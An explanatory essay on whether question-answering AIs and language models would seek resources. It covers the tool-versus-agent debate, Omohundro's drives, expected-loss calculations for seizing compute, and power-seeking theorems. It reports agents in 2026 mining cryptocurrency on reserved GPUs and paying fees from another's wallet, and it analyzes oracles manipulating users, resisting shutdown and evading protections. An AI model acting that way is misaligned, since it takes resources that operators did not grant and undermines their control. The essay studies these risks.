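# Would an accuracy-maximizing oracle acquire resources, and do language models?

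## Oracles, language models and what counts as acquiring resources

In writing about AI risk, an oracle is an AI whose only intended way of acting on the world is to answer questions. The idea appeals because it seems to offer the benefits of a very capable machine without the dangers. People would get the answers and keep every decision about what to do with them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Early writers on AI risk worried partly that a machine built to answer as accurately as possible would try to get more computers, data and influence, since all of these would improve its answers.

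Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are probably the closest existing thing to an oracle. They answer questions on almost any subject, and in ordinary conversation they do not seek more computers. Yet in 2026, some language models that developers assigned computer tasks took things that nobody had given them. Whether this evidence supports or undermines the early argument depends on what kind of machine the argument was about and what counts as taking.

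### Oracles, tools and agents

The word "oracle" describes what comes out of a machine. It leaves open what goes on inside, and in particular whether the machine has an aim. Early writers mostly filled that gap with a utility maximizer, a system that ranks outcomes by a single measure and picks the action with the highest expected value on it. If U(o) is the score of an outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome after an action a, the system picks the action for which the sum

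Σ P(o | a) × U(o), taken over all outcomes o,

is largest. Suppose U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that can do nothing except name an answer will name the likeliest. Now let the system also copy itself onto a second computer before it answers, and let the copying raise its chance of being right from 80% to 85%. The formula picks the copying, because nothing in U counts against it. An accuracy-maximizing oracle is an oracle that follows the formula this far: it chooses whatever it expects to make its answers most accurate, including actions other than answering.

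Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that nobody had to build the machine this way. His example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function to the program's behavior, as to any behavior, but no single quantity drives its operation.

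Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person to read, while the agent carries out A.

Karnofsky also distinguishes tools from oracles. The oracles in the literature were either agents that people hoped to confine or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas a tool has no wants. This difference matters most when it comes to acquiring resources. A critic might object that a tool has to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool recommends what to collect and explains why, and people decide whether to do it. Similarly, if a tool found that more computers would improve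 its answers, it would only report this, while an agent would try to get them.

Karnofsky's sharpest complaint was that his opponents had assumed a central utility function without arguing for it. The fuller copy of the passage, posted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, cites a 2008 paper by Omohundro on the goals that advanced AIs would have. That paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", which makes the disputed premise part of the definition. Drexler (2019) wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of very advanced AI typically posit a rational agent directed by a utility function, an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers.

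The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools even at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside databases or programs to consult should give better answers than one that has these choices made for it. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool and will sometimes do better, since it can always choose not to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon (how far ahead a system accounts for the consequences of its choices) for exploration to be worthwhile. Even if these assumptions hold, the argument mainly supports a forecast about what people will build. It does not show that the resulting agents will take anything without permission, since people might give them every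 resource they use.

In engineering, "agent" now also means a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on computers or people. An agent in this sense may or may not maximize anything.

### How developers make and use a language model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they collect an immense body of text and train a neural network to predict the next piece of it. After each error, the training program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the correct continuation more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developers, not the model, choose the chips and the text. The result is a base model, which will continue any text it is given.

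A base model is awkward to use, so developers train it further. They may show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes the behavior that earned higher rewards more likely. The reward comes from a grader, which can be a person, another model or a program. The grader's score reflects human preferences when the question is about tone or helpfulness. In mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the result, and much of the recent progress has come from RL on such tasks.

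Pretraining rewards matching the text, including its errors, and RL rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so neither stage rewards accuracy as such. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. Its example is next-word prediction, which overlaps only partly with the aim of giving people accurate and helpful information. The claim that a language model is a machine for maximizing the accuracy of its answers therefore needs evidence, and it may be false.

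RL also changed how models answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately answered "sugar cube" and made up reasons to fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly chose a coffee bean. Reasoning this way takes more test-time compute, which is the computing power used to answer rather than to train the model.

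For some uses, the last step is to connect the model to tools. Software around the model passes its output to a web browser, a command line or a file that serves as memory, feeds the result back, and repeats this until the task ends. The user typically states the goal in ordinary language, and the model works out the intermediate steps, sometimes over many hours, with much less human supervision than in a conversation.

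### Three kinds of present system

Sorting these systems by which resources each can decide to use, and which others each could reach, is useful for judging whether they acquire resources.

| Kind of system | What it produces | What it can spend | How it could get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | Probabilities for the next piece of text | A set amount of computation for each piece | No route of its own |
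| Question-answerer with a fixed budget | An answer, often after written reasoning | Reasoning, up to a limit set by the operator | Only through what its answers lead people to do |
| Agent with tools | Commands, messages and files as well as answers | The machines, accounts and money in its charge | Directly, through the tools |

Which kind a system is depends more on its set-up than on its model. A developer can use the same weights for a chatbot and an agent, and many products fall between the rows. ChatGPT, for instance, has a chat interface and web access, so a user who asks it to look something up is using an agent, though one with few tools.

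The question-answerer is the closest of the three to an oracle, judged by its output. It differs from a tool in Karnofsky's sense, although both give a person a result and stop. Karnofsky's tool also displays the options it considered and the score of each, and its programmers can see that no overall aim drives the calculation. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to an output. We therefore have to treat the absence of a hidden aim in a chatbot as a hypothesis and test it against the chatbot's training and behavior, whereas for Google Maps it was close to a fact about the design.

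### Spending a budget and acquiring one

Unsanctioned acquisition means obtaining compute, money, data, access or influence that the operator (the person or company running the system) did not grant. Using granted resources does not count, however large the amount. A reasoning model that works for an hour on a hard problem uses far more computing power than one that replies at once, but it stays within a limit that people set. An agent that buys a data set with a company card, as instructed, is also using granted resources, but guessing a server's password to copy the same data set would be unsanctioned acquisition.

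The early argument was about what the machine would do. AI systems use far more computing power than they did ten years ago and give better answers as a result, but people bought that computing power. Counting those purchases as evidence would make the argument too easy to confirm.

Compute is the resource that comes up most in discussions of oracles. A system could obtain more of it by renting processors or by taking a larger share of those it already runs on. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the experimental agent ROME did something similar when it used graphics processors that its developers had set aside for its training to mine cryptocurrency, without instruction or authorization. Time is a close substitute for compute, and a system can gain time by extending a deadline or continuing to run after its operator meant it to stop.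 Money buys most other resources. Data can be measurements that bear on a question or a file containing the answers. Access includes passwords, administrator rights and internet connections, which are useful mostly for what they let a system reach or do.

Influence over people differs from other resources because a system can gain it without any tools. According to Gwern, one problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw in oracles is that their answers might manipulate users into asking easier questions. Even honest answers can change what people do. When thousands of drivers follow the same directions, for example, they change the traffic that the directions were meant to predict. An oracle cut off from every network could still affect the outside world through its answers, and this kind of influence is the hardest to police because there is no sharp line between informing people and steering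 them. A plain request, such as telling the user that a longer search would help, is safely on the informing side, and it is what Karnofsky's tool does.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) draw the boundary a little differently in *SysAdmin*, which puts language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and tests them for power-seeking. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For each task, they set the minimum resources and permissions needed and measure how far the model exceeds them. In one example, the task is to create an account that lets an auditor read the system's logs. A model counts as seeking power if it also gives itself administrator rights that need no password.

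Their test is whether the task needs the resources, whereas unsanctioned acquisition depends on whether the agent had permission to take them. The two tests usually give the same result, but not always. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an OpenAI research model that had to get a trading app running on a test network and paid the fees from someone else's wallet, though its instructions gave it neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. The task required those fees, so a test of need alone might not count this as acquiring resources, but a test of permission does. The tokens had little real-world value, which affects how much harm the model did but not whether the acquisition was unsanctioned. The tests can also differ in the other direction, since an agent that uses its whole allowance on a trivial job has used more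 than it needed but acquired nothing.

### The question

The behavior that the early writers predicted is absent in ordinary chat but present in some agent runs of 2026. One explanation for the absence is that the early writers assumed the wrong design. They reasoned about a utility maximizer, and a program that developers train to continue text and to please graders may not be one. The other explanation is that chatbots have so far been unable to see that more resources would help, plan how to get them, and carry out the plan. If the first explanation is right, a much more capable chatbot of the same kind should still leave other people's computers alone, whereas if the second is right, the behavior should appear as models improve.

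Comparing chatbots with agents does not show what causes a system to acquire resources, because the two differ in several ways at once. An agent has the means to acquire resources, it often works toward a goal over many steps, and its developers may have trained it on tasks where only the final result earned a reward. Any of these differences could be the cause.

Karnofsky's side of the old dispute also forecast that advanced AI should be expected to work as a tool by default, and *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats this forecast as concrete enough to check. If the early writers described a design that nobody went on to build, their conclusion has little bearing on chatbots, however capable chatbots become. But if chatbots have behaved well only because they lacked capability, their behavior so far is no evidence against the early writers, and the agent runs of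 2026 may be the first cases of what those writers described.

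## The argument that an oracle would want more computers

The best-known form of the argument involves the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that went unproved from 1859 until November 2026, when AI helped to prove it. Long before then, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine working on the hypothesis might take over the whole Earth to build supercomputers to help it find a proof. Readers usually encounter the remark second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, names Minsky only as a possible origin.

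Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller early version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Someone asks an AI to solve the hypothesis, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, the charity that Karnofsky later criticized.

Yudkowsky saw two ways for this to happen. The AI might have wider goals that include human welfare, pursue the proof as one small step toward them, and fail to foresee that this step would ruin everything else. He thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice the problem, and developers would already have seen many smaller mistakes of the same sort in the laboratory. Or the designers might make the proof the machine's only final goal, so that nothing in the goal counts against the destruction. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering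 stupidity", and he was warning against the design rather than predicting that anyone would build it.

He also addresses the objection that a machine would stop once it had enough computers. Converting the last planet into computers might add almost nothing to the chance of success, but a machine that puts no value on leaving the planet alone will still do it. A goal that stays fulfilled once achieved does limit the machine, because the machine then has no further reason even to keep existing. Producing a proof looks like such a goal, but producing a *correct* proof is less clearly one, since the machine could always use more hardware to check its work again.

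### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the point from one mathematical problem to almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives* (which Karnofsky cited by its publication date, 2008), described "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in concern for the people who lose them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, applied this to computing power. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will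 develop subgoals of getting both, which will motivate it to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro made both a conditional claim and a forecast, and they need different evidence. The conditional claim is clearest in a later restatement. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says that anyone whose goal is to play good chess, and who would play better with more resources, should try to get them. This is hard to dispute, though it leaves out the downsides of trying and the likelihood of success. It is also a claim about what a rational player should do, so it predicts what a machine will do only if the machine reasons this way and acts on the result.

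Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to converge on a design that reasons this way, whether its builders had started from neural networks, theorem provers or something else. His argument relies on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation if its choices do not amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility function, meaning it can lose resources and get nothing in return by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Competition among people or animals removes only the flaws that some rival is currently exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every such flaw and repair all those worth the effort, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

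For an oracle, this forecast is weaker than it looks. The theorem requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are about. A program that ranks only the answers it could give to the present question, on the computer it already has, can be consistent, and nobody could exploit it by offering it a data center. The mechanism also assumes a system that rewrites itself to serve its existing goals. If developers do the rewriting, they will remove the flaws that bother them, which may be quite different from the flaws the system would remove.

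Omohundro's definition allows designers to counteract a drive, so a well-behaved chatbot does not refute him. But he doubted that barriers would work. He expected a truly intelligent system to treat operating-system protections that keep it away from its own code as problems to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself.

Some critics accepted that machines would find resources useful but disputed how they would get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a 2008 argument by Waser that cooperation and trade also serve most goals, so intelligent systems should tend toward ethical behavior. This matters more for an oracle than for most machines because its operator also wants good answers, and the easiest way to get more computers may be to ask for them. If the operator agreed, the oracle would acquire resources without doing anything unsanctioned, so showing that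 it would want more computers doesn't show that it would take them without permission.

### The dispute over tools

Karnofsky criticized both Omohundro's paper and the 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for assuming a utility function. If an oracle is an agent in a box, only the box keeps it from acquiring more computers, since the machine inside already has a drive that would make them attractive.

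Karnofsky had sketched his alternative, the tool, as a few lines of code in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which they published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program infers the user's values from the request, scores the possible actions by those values, and reports the best one in its last line.

The claim that a program of this kind would be safe depends on its design. Karnofsky predicted that tools would be the default because practically all existing software can run this way. His prediction also depends on programmers being able to separate scoring options from executing them. He suspected that intelligence always involves this separation, but was not highly confident of it, and he allowed that some routes to advanced AI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. He also denied that self-improvement must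 lead to agents, since a developer could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that "show the user the best plan" sounds harmless mainly because it is in English. Written as mathematics, it becomes something like "choose the display that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth". The program is still choosing among actions, because it selects what to display in order to optimize the state of a person's mind.

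Yudkowsky also doubted that a program could score every option. Google Maps does not check every route, and harder problems require inventing new ways to search. He pointed out that it took researchers 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. This brings the tool closer to making decisions about resources, because choosing which programs to run also means choosing how to use computing power.

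Still, Yudkowsky's reply does not show that the program would seize hardware, and he did not say that any particular failure was certain. A program that picks the best display while running on fixed hardware has no step that evaluates renting a data center. The reply does show that the last line of Karnofsky's program can contain an unstated objective, and that this objective may concern people. It therefore supports the worry that an oracle would influence people more than the worry that it would acquire computers.

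The two also disagreed about what people would build. Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without human approval, although the programs people notice are the ones that make suggestions. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without a person approving each action.

Gwern develops this into an economic forecast. If human review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process, so the incentive to remove the human grows as the program improves. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, for example, the humans at first added a good deal, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The forecast has held up fairly well, given how many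 companies now sell agents, but it concerns what customers want. Most of the essay doesn't assume that tools themselves have ambitions, though its title, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, could suggest that they do.

A very capable tool would contain its own planning processes, and Gwern suggests that these might discover dangerous subgoals while working out how to plan, and then execute them. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. If Gwern is right, a program with no overall aim could still contain parts that evaluate actions nobody asked it to consider.

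### Five conditions

These texts contain most of what is needed to state the argument with its assumptions in the open. An oracle will try to get more computing power if all of the following hold:

1. It pursues accuracy as a goal, and nothing else that it pursues outweighs the gain.
2. More compute would raise its accuracy.
3. It considers actions other than answering.
4. Its horizon covers the payoff, so that it counts the better answers that the extra compute would bring.
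5. It expects the attempt to succeed, with a high enough probability to justify what failure would cost.

Each writer tends to argue for some of these and assume the others. The Riemann story stipulates the machine's goal and assumes that taking over the Earth would work. Omohundro tried to derive the goal-directed reasoning from self-improvement. Karnofsky's tool has no goal of its own, and the only action it considers for itself is displaying its results. Gwern mainly gives reasons to expect systems that consider a wider range of actions, and says that oracles in the original sense remain mostly hypothetical because nobody knows how to write down the utility function they would need.

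The assumption about compute seems the safest, though it fails for some questions. More processors won't help an oracle predict tomorrow's coin toss, and if the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made, the oracle needs data instead. The story may be about a proof because the argument is strongest in mathematics, where the oracle already has all the information it needs and only has to do the calculation.

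The conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient for an oracle to try to get more compute. They are not necessary, since a system might acquire processors out of trained habit, without comparing its options. For the attempt to be unsanctioned, the oracle must also judge taking compute to be better than asking for it, either because it expects the operator to refuse or because its goals give it no reason to wait for permission.

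### What the attempt is worth

A small calculation makes the later conditions more precise. It needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what turns out to be true. The Brier score is a common one. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the oracle gives to "yes", and let x be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle's loss is

(p − x)²,

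and a lower loss is better. A confident correct answer costs 0, a confident wrong answer costs 1, and a guess of 50% always costs 0.25.

Now suppose that the oracle is calibrated, so that of all the things it calls 80% likely, 80% happen. With probability p the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − p it is p². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At 80% this comes to 0.16. Suppose that ten times the compute would let the oracle reach 95%, where the expected loss is only 0.0475. The oracle can answer now, or it can first try to get the compute, with a probability s of succeeding. If a failed attempt leaves it with loss F, trying is better when

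s × 0.0475 + (1 − s) × F < 0.16.

If failure uses up the oracle's time, it has to guess, and F is 0.25. Trying is then worthwhile only if s is above 0.09/0.2025, or about 44%. If the operator instead scores a failed attempt as a confident wrong answer, F is 1 and the threshold rises to about 88%. If the oracle can still answer as well as before after failing, trying is worthwhile whenever s is above zero.

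The threshold also depends on how accurate the oracle already is. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which trying is worthwhile, for the oracle above and for a more accurate one that extra compute would improve from 95% to 99%.

| After a failed attempt, the oracle | From 80% to 95% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| answers as well as before | any chance | any chance |
| has to guess | 44% | 84% |
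| gets the score of a confident wrong answer | 88% | 96% |

A more accurate oracle has less to gain from trying to acquire resources and more to lose if the attempt fails, so it should be more cautious. Greater capability makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but on questions the oracle can already answer, it also raises the chance of success needed to justify one. The incentive is strongest when a capable oracle faces questions that are still too hard for it.

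The Brier score can do little to deter an oracle that expects to succeed, because the worst possible loss on a single question is 1. If the oracle puts its chance of success at 90%, trying would be a bad bet only if failure brought a loss above 1.17. The deterrent would have to come from something else in the oracle's goals.

When the oracle has many questions to answer, its horizon matters. Suppose it is certain to get the compute, but the effort forces it to guess on the first 10 questions. Each guess adds 0.09 to its loss compared with answering normally, for a total of 0.9. After that, the extra compute lowers its loss by 0.1125 per question. It takes 8 more questions to make up the 0.9, so acquiring compute gives a lower total loss only if the horizon extends past question 18. An oracle whose horizon ends at question 15 would not acquire the compute, and neither would one that considers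 only the current question.

A long horizon can also make up for a low chance of success. Suppose the attempt causes the same initial loss but succeeds only one time in ten, and the oracle returns to its usual 80% if it fails. The average gain on each later question falls to 0.01125, but the total gain still exceeds the initial loss from the 91st question on. A widely used chatbot answers more questions than that in seconds. But this result depends on failure being temporary. If a failed attempt left the oracle guessing forever, the expected gain on each later question would be positive only if the chance of success exceeded 44%. Below that, no horizon would be long enough.

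This suggests building an oracle that maximizes the accuracy of only its current answer. That safeguard would rule out investments that take ten questions to complete, but not the case at the start of the example, where the oracle gets the compute before it answers any questions and benefits from it immediately.

### Easier questions instead of better hardware

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats both hardware and influence as things that could serve a machine's goals. More hardware is one means of cognitive enhancement, which Bostrom says an agent would value very highly "at least in this special case", where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. This claim does not settle whether an oracle would be such an agent.

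Gwern summarizes several problems that Bostrom raised about oracles. Designers might tell an oracle to use only certain resources, but its understanding of what counts as a "resource", or as staying inside the box, could change as it learned more about the world, and the limit might then stop excluding what they meant it to exclude. The oracle might also steer its users toward easier questions, or change the world to make it simpler and easier to predict.

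Under the Brier score, an oracle could lower its average loss by getting users to ask easier questions. Suppose it is 99% sure and calibrated on some class of questions, for an expected loss of 0.0099. If it could get users to replace three quarters of their hard questions with these, its average loss would fall from 0.16 to about 0.047. That is as good as ten times the compute, and it takes no new hardware. Scoring an oracle on average accuracy while letting its answers affect what people ask next creates this incentive for any oracle that looks ahead, though whether it responds depends on the oracle. Fixing the list of questions in advance would remove this particular incentive.

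Predictions that influence their own outcome are harder to deal with. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky discusses an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction of an early death come true. The answer scores well on both accuracy and the question's stated aim, even though it did terrible harm. Fixing the questions in advance would not help, because the answer affects what the question is about.

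Because answers alone can influence people, the argument needs only that the oracle considers the effects of its answers when choosing them, which is a weaker condition than considering other actions. If it does, it could also get more hardware by choosing answers that persuade people to supply it.

### Bad odds or no comparison

The calculation sharpens the two explanations for why chatbots leave other people's computers alone. The capability explanation is that a chatbot's chance of success is too low. Suppose the oracle in the example rates its chance at 5% and would have to guess if it failed. Trying has an expected loss of about 0.24, against 0.16 for simply answering, so it answers. To an observer, it would seem not to want more hardware. If its chance rose to 99%, the expected loss from trying would drop to about 0.05, and the oracle would try to acquire the computers even though its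 goal hadn't changed.

According to the design explanation, the system never compares 0.24 with 0.16. It answers because its training shaped it to answer, and no step in the process assigns a value to having more processors. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 99% changes nothing, because nothing in the system uses that number. On this account, the system fails at least one of the conditions, which is enough to stop the argument from applying: accuracy is not its goal, it considers no action except answering, or its horizon stops at the present answer.

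The explanations therefore imply different behavior when acquiring compute becomes easy. Researchers could test this by giving a system an obvious way to get more compute, one that is likely to work and would improve its answers, and seeing whether the system takes it. A refusal would count against the capability explanation, but only if the system understood that the opportunity existed and that the compute would help. Otherwise the experiment would have raised the actual chance of success without changing the system's estimate of it, which is what its decision depends on. A system might also refuse because another goal, such as respecting the operator's wishes, outweighs accuracy. That refusal would also be due to the system's design, but it would differ from having no goal at all, and it might be less stable if further training changed how the system weighs its goals.

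If the capability explanation is right, clumsy and unsuccessful attempts to acquire resources should appear before competent ones, because systems that pursue accuracy and judge their own chances badly will sometimes be overconfident. Yudkowsky expected something similar in 2001, when he wrote that nobody would meet a Riemann hypothesis catastrophe without having seen many smaller failures first.

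## What the theorems on power-seeking prove about an oracle

Omohundro argued informally that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to seek resources, and several researchers have since tried to prove a version of this. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It cites Minsky's story of a machine that turns the planet into computers, and critics who thought such stories projected human instincts onto machines. Its theorems show that a tendency to seek power, in a certain sense, can come from the structure of a machine's environment, without any such instinct.

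### Counting reward functions

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action taken. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected value of

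R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

as large as possible, where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states visited in order. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. At γ = 0.5, a reward loses half its weight with each step of delay. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average matters.

Take a robot in a world with four states. It starts in a hallway, where it can either switch itself off for good or enter the kitchen. From the kitchen it can go on to the garden. It can stay in either place or move between them, but it can't return to the hallway. Suppose that being off, being in the kitchen and being in the garden carry rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. (The hallway's reward makes no difference, because the robot leaves at once either way.)

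| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move for a patient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Enter the kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Enter the kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Enter the kitchen |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Enter the kitchen |

Four of the six reward functions favor staying on, because two of the three places where the robot could end up lie beyond the kitchen door. In the fourth row, the robot stays on only if it is patient enough (γ above 0.5) to pass through a worthless kitchen to reach the garden. With a lower γ, it would switch itself off, and the six cases would split evenly.

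Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, and the kitchen has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. They then prove that if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, with the states relabeled, the action with more options tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states favor the action with more options as favor the other.

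It is not true by definition that most goals favor seeking power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the state with more power has only a one in three chance of being optimal, so most goals in that environment don't favor it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

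- **Optimality.** The agent follows an exactly optimal policy, in a finite world that it can observe completely.
- **A spread of reward functions.** Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice, since designers try to choose good ones.
- **Symmetry.** The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this.
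- **Patience.** The result above holds at any discount rate, but few environments have the symmetry it needs. A broader result, which Turner and colleagues use to argue that agents tend to avoid being shut down, applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward.

The theorems are not specifically about computers or other resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

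### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Real training rarely produces an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. It considers decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function that developers use in training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes it favor A into one that makes it favor B. If n rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

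In the robot's case, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for either the kitchen or the garden. That gives n = 2, which matches the four rows against two in the table. Even a procedure that picks a final outcome at random meets the condition for B, because B contains more outcomes. A procedure that picks the same outcome whatever its setting does not meet the condition.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, explores so poorly that it wouldn't leave that room under any of the reward functions they consider, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is. They expected training methods to become more retargetable as they improved. They thought the RL agents of 2022 were harmless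 because the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. This is similar, in mathematical form, to the explanation that chatbots leave other people's computers alone because they lack the ability to do otherwise.

But their paper also contains a distinction that helps the design explanation. A procedure can be retargetable over its immediate actions without being retargetable over final outcomes, which they consider less concerning. Chatbots are clearly retargetable over answers, since developers can train the same model to be curt or chatty. But if developers grade each answer separately and give the model no tools, it is hard to see how any grades would teach it to rent a server.

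### One goal rather than most goals

Accuracy is a single goal, so it corresponds to one row of the table. With the rewards in the first row, the robot switches itself off, and the four rows that favor the kitchen don't affect what it does. Turner and colleagues note that their results apply to individual reward functions. They mean that one can start from any single reward function and count its rearrangements, but most rearrangements of a reward for correct answers no longer reward correct answers.

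Suppose an oracle's reward is its chance of being right. It can answer a question at once, with an 80% chance of being right, or first take over a second computer and then answer, with a 95% chance. Each route leads to one final state, so neither keeps more options open, and the theorems predict no tendency either way. But comparing the rewards directly shows that the oracle will take over the computer if 0.95γ is greater than 0.80, that is, if the discount factor γ is above about 0.84.

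If we subtract 0.2 from the reward for any answer that used a computer without permission, taking the computer is worth at most 0.75, so the oracle answers at once, however patient it is. The theorems apply in the same way to both versions, because the states and the routes between them are the same and only the reward differs.

To reach a conclusion about an oracle, we have to add roughly the five conditions of the informal argument. Those conditions are enough to reach the conclusion without counting other goals. The condition that the oracle pursues accuracy as a goal is also harder to meet than it looks. Turner and colleagues themselves note that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to maximize reward elsewhere.

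### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges an earlier step by distinguishing whether resources would be valuable to an agent from whether it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk.

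Gallow then grants his opponents the assumption that we should think of a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. These desires can be about anything in how the world goes, including what the agent itself does. Under this assumption, he proves that in any one-off decision the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two given acts, such as seizing a data center or leaving it alone.

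He does find three biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. None of them amounts to a general drive for resources. An agent that improves its own thinking might even leave more to chance, because it can't predict what it will decide afterward. A bias toward more choices doesn't protect the agent's life either. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Other things being equal, it will tend to play, because playing offers more possible choices later.

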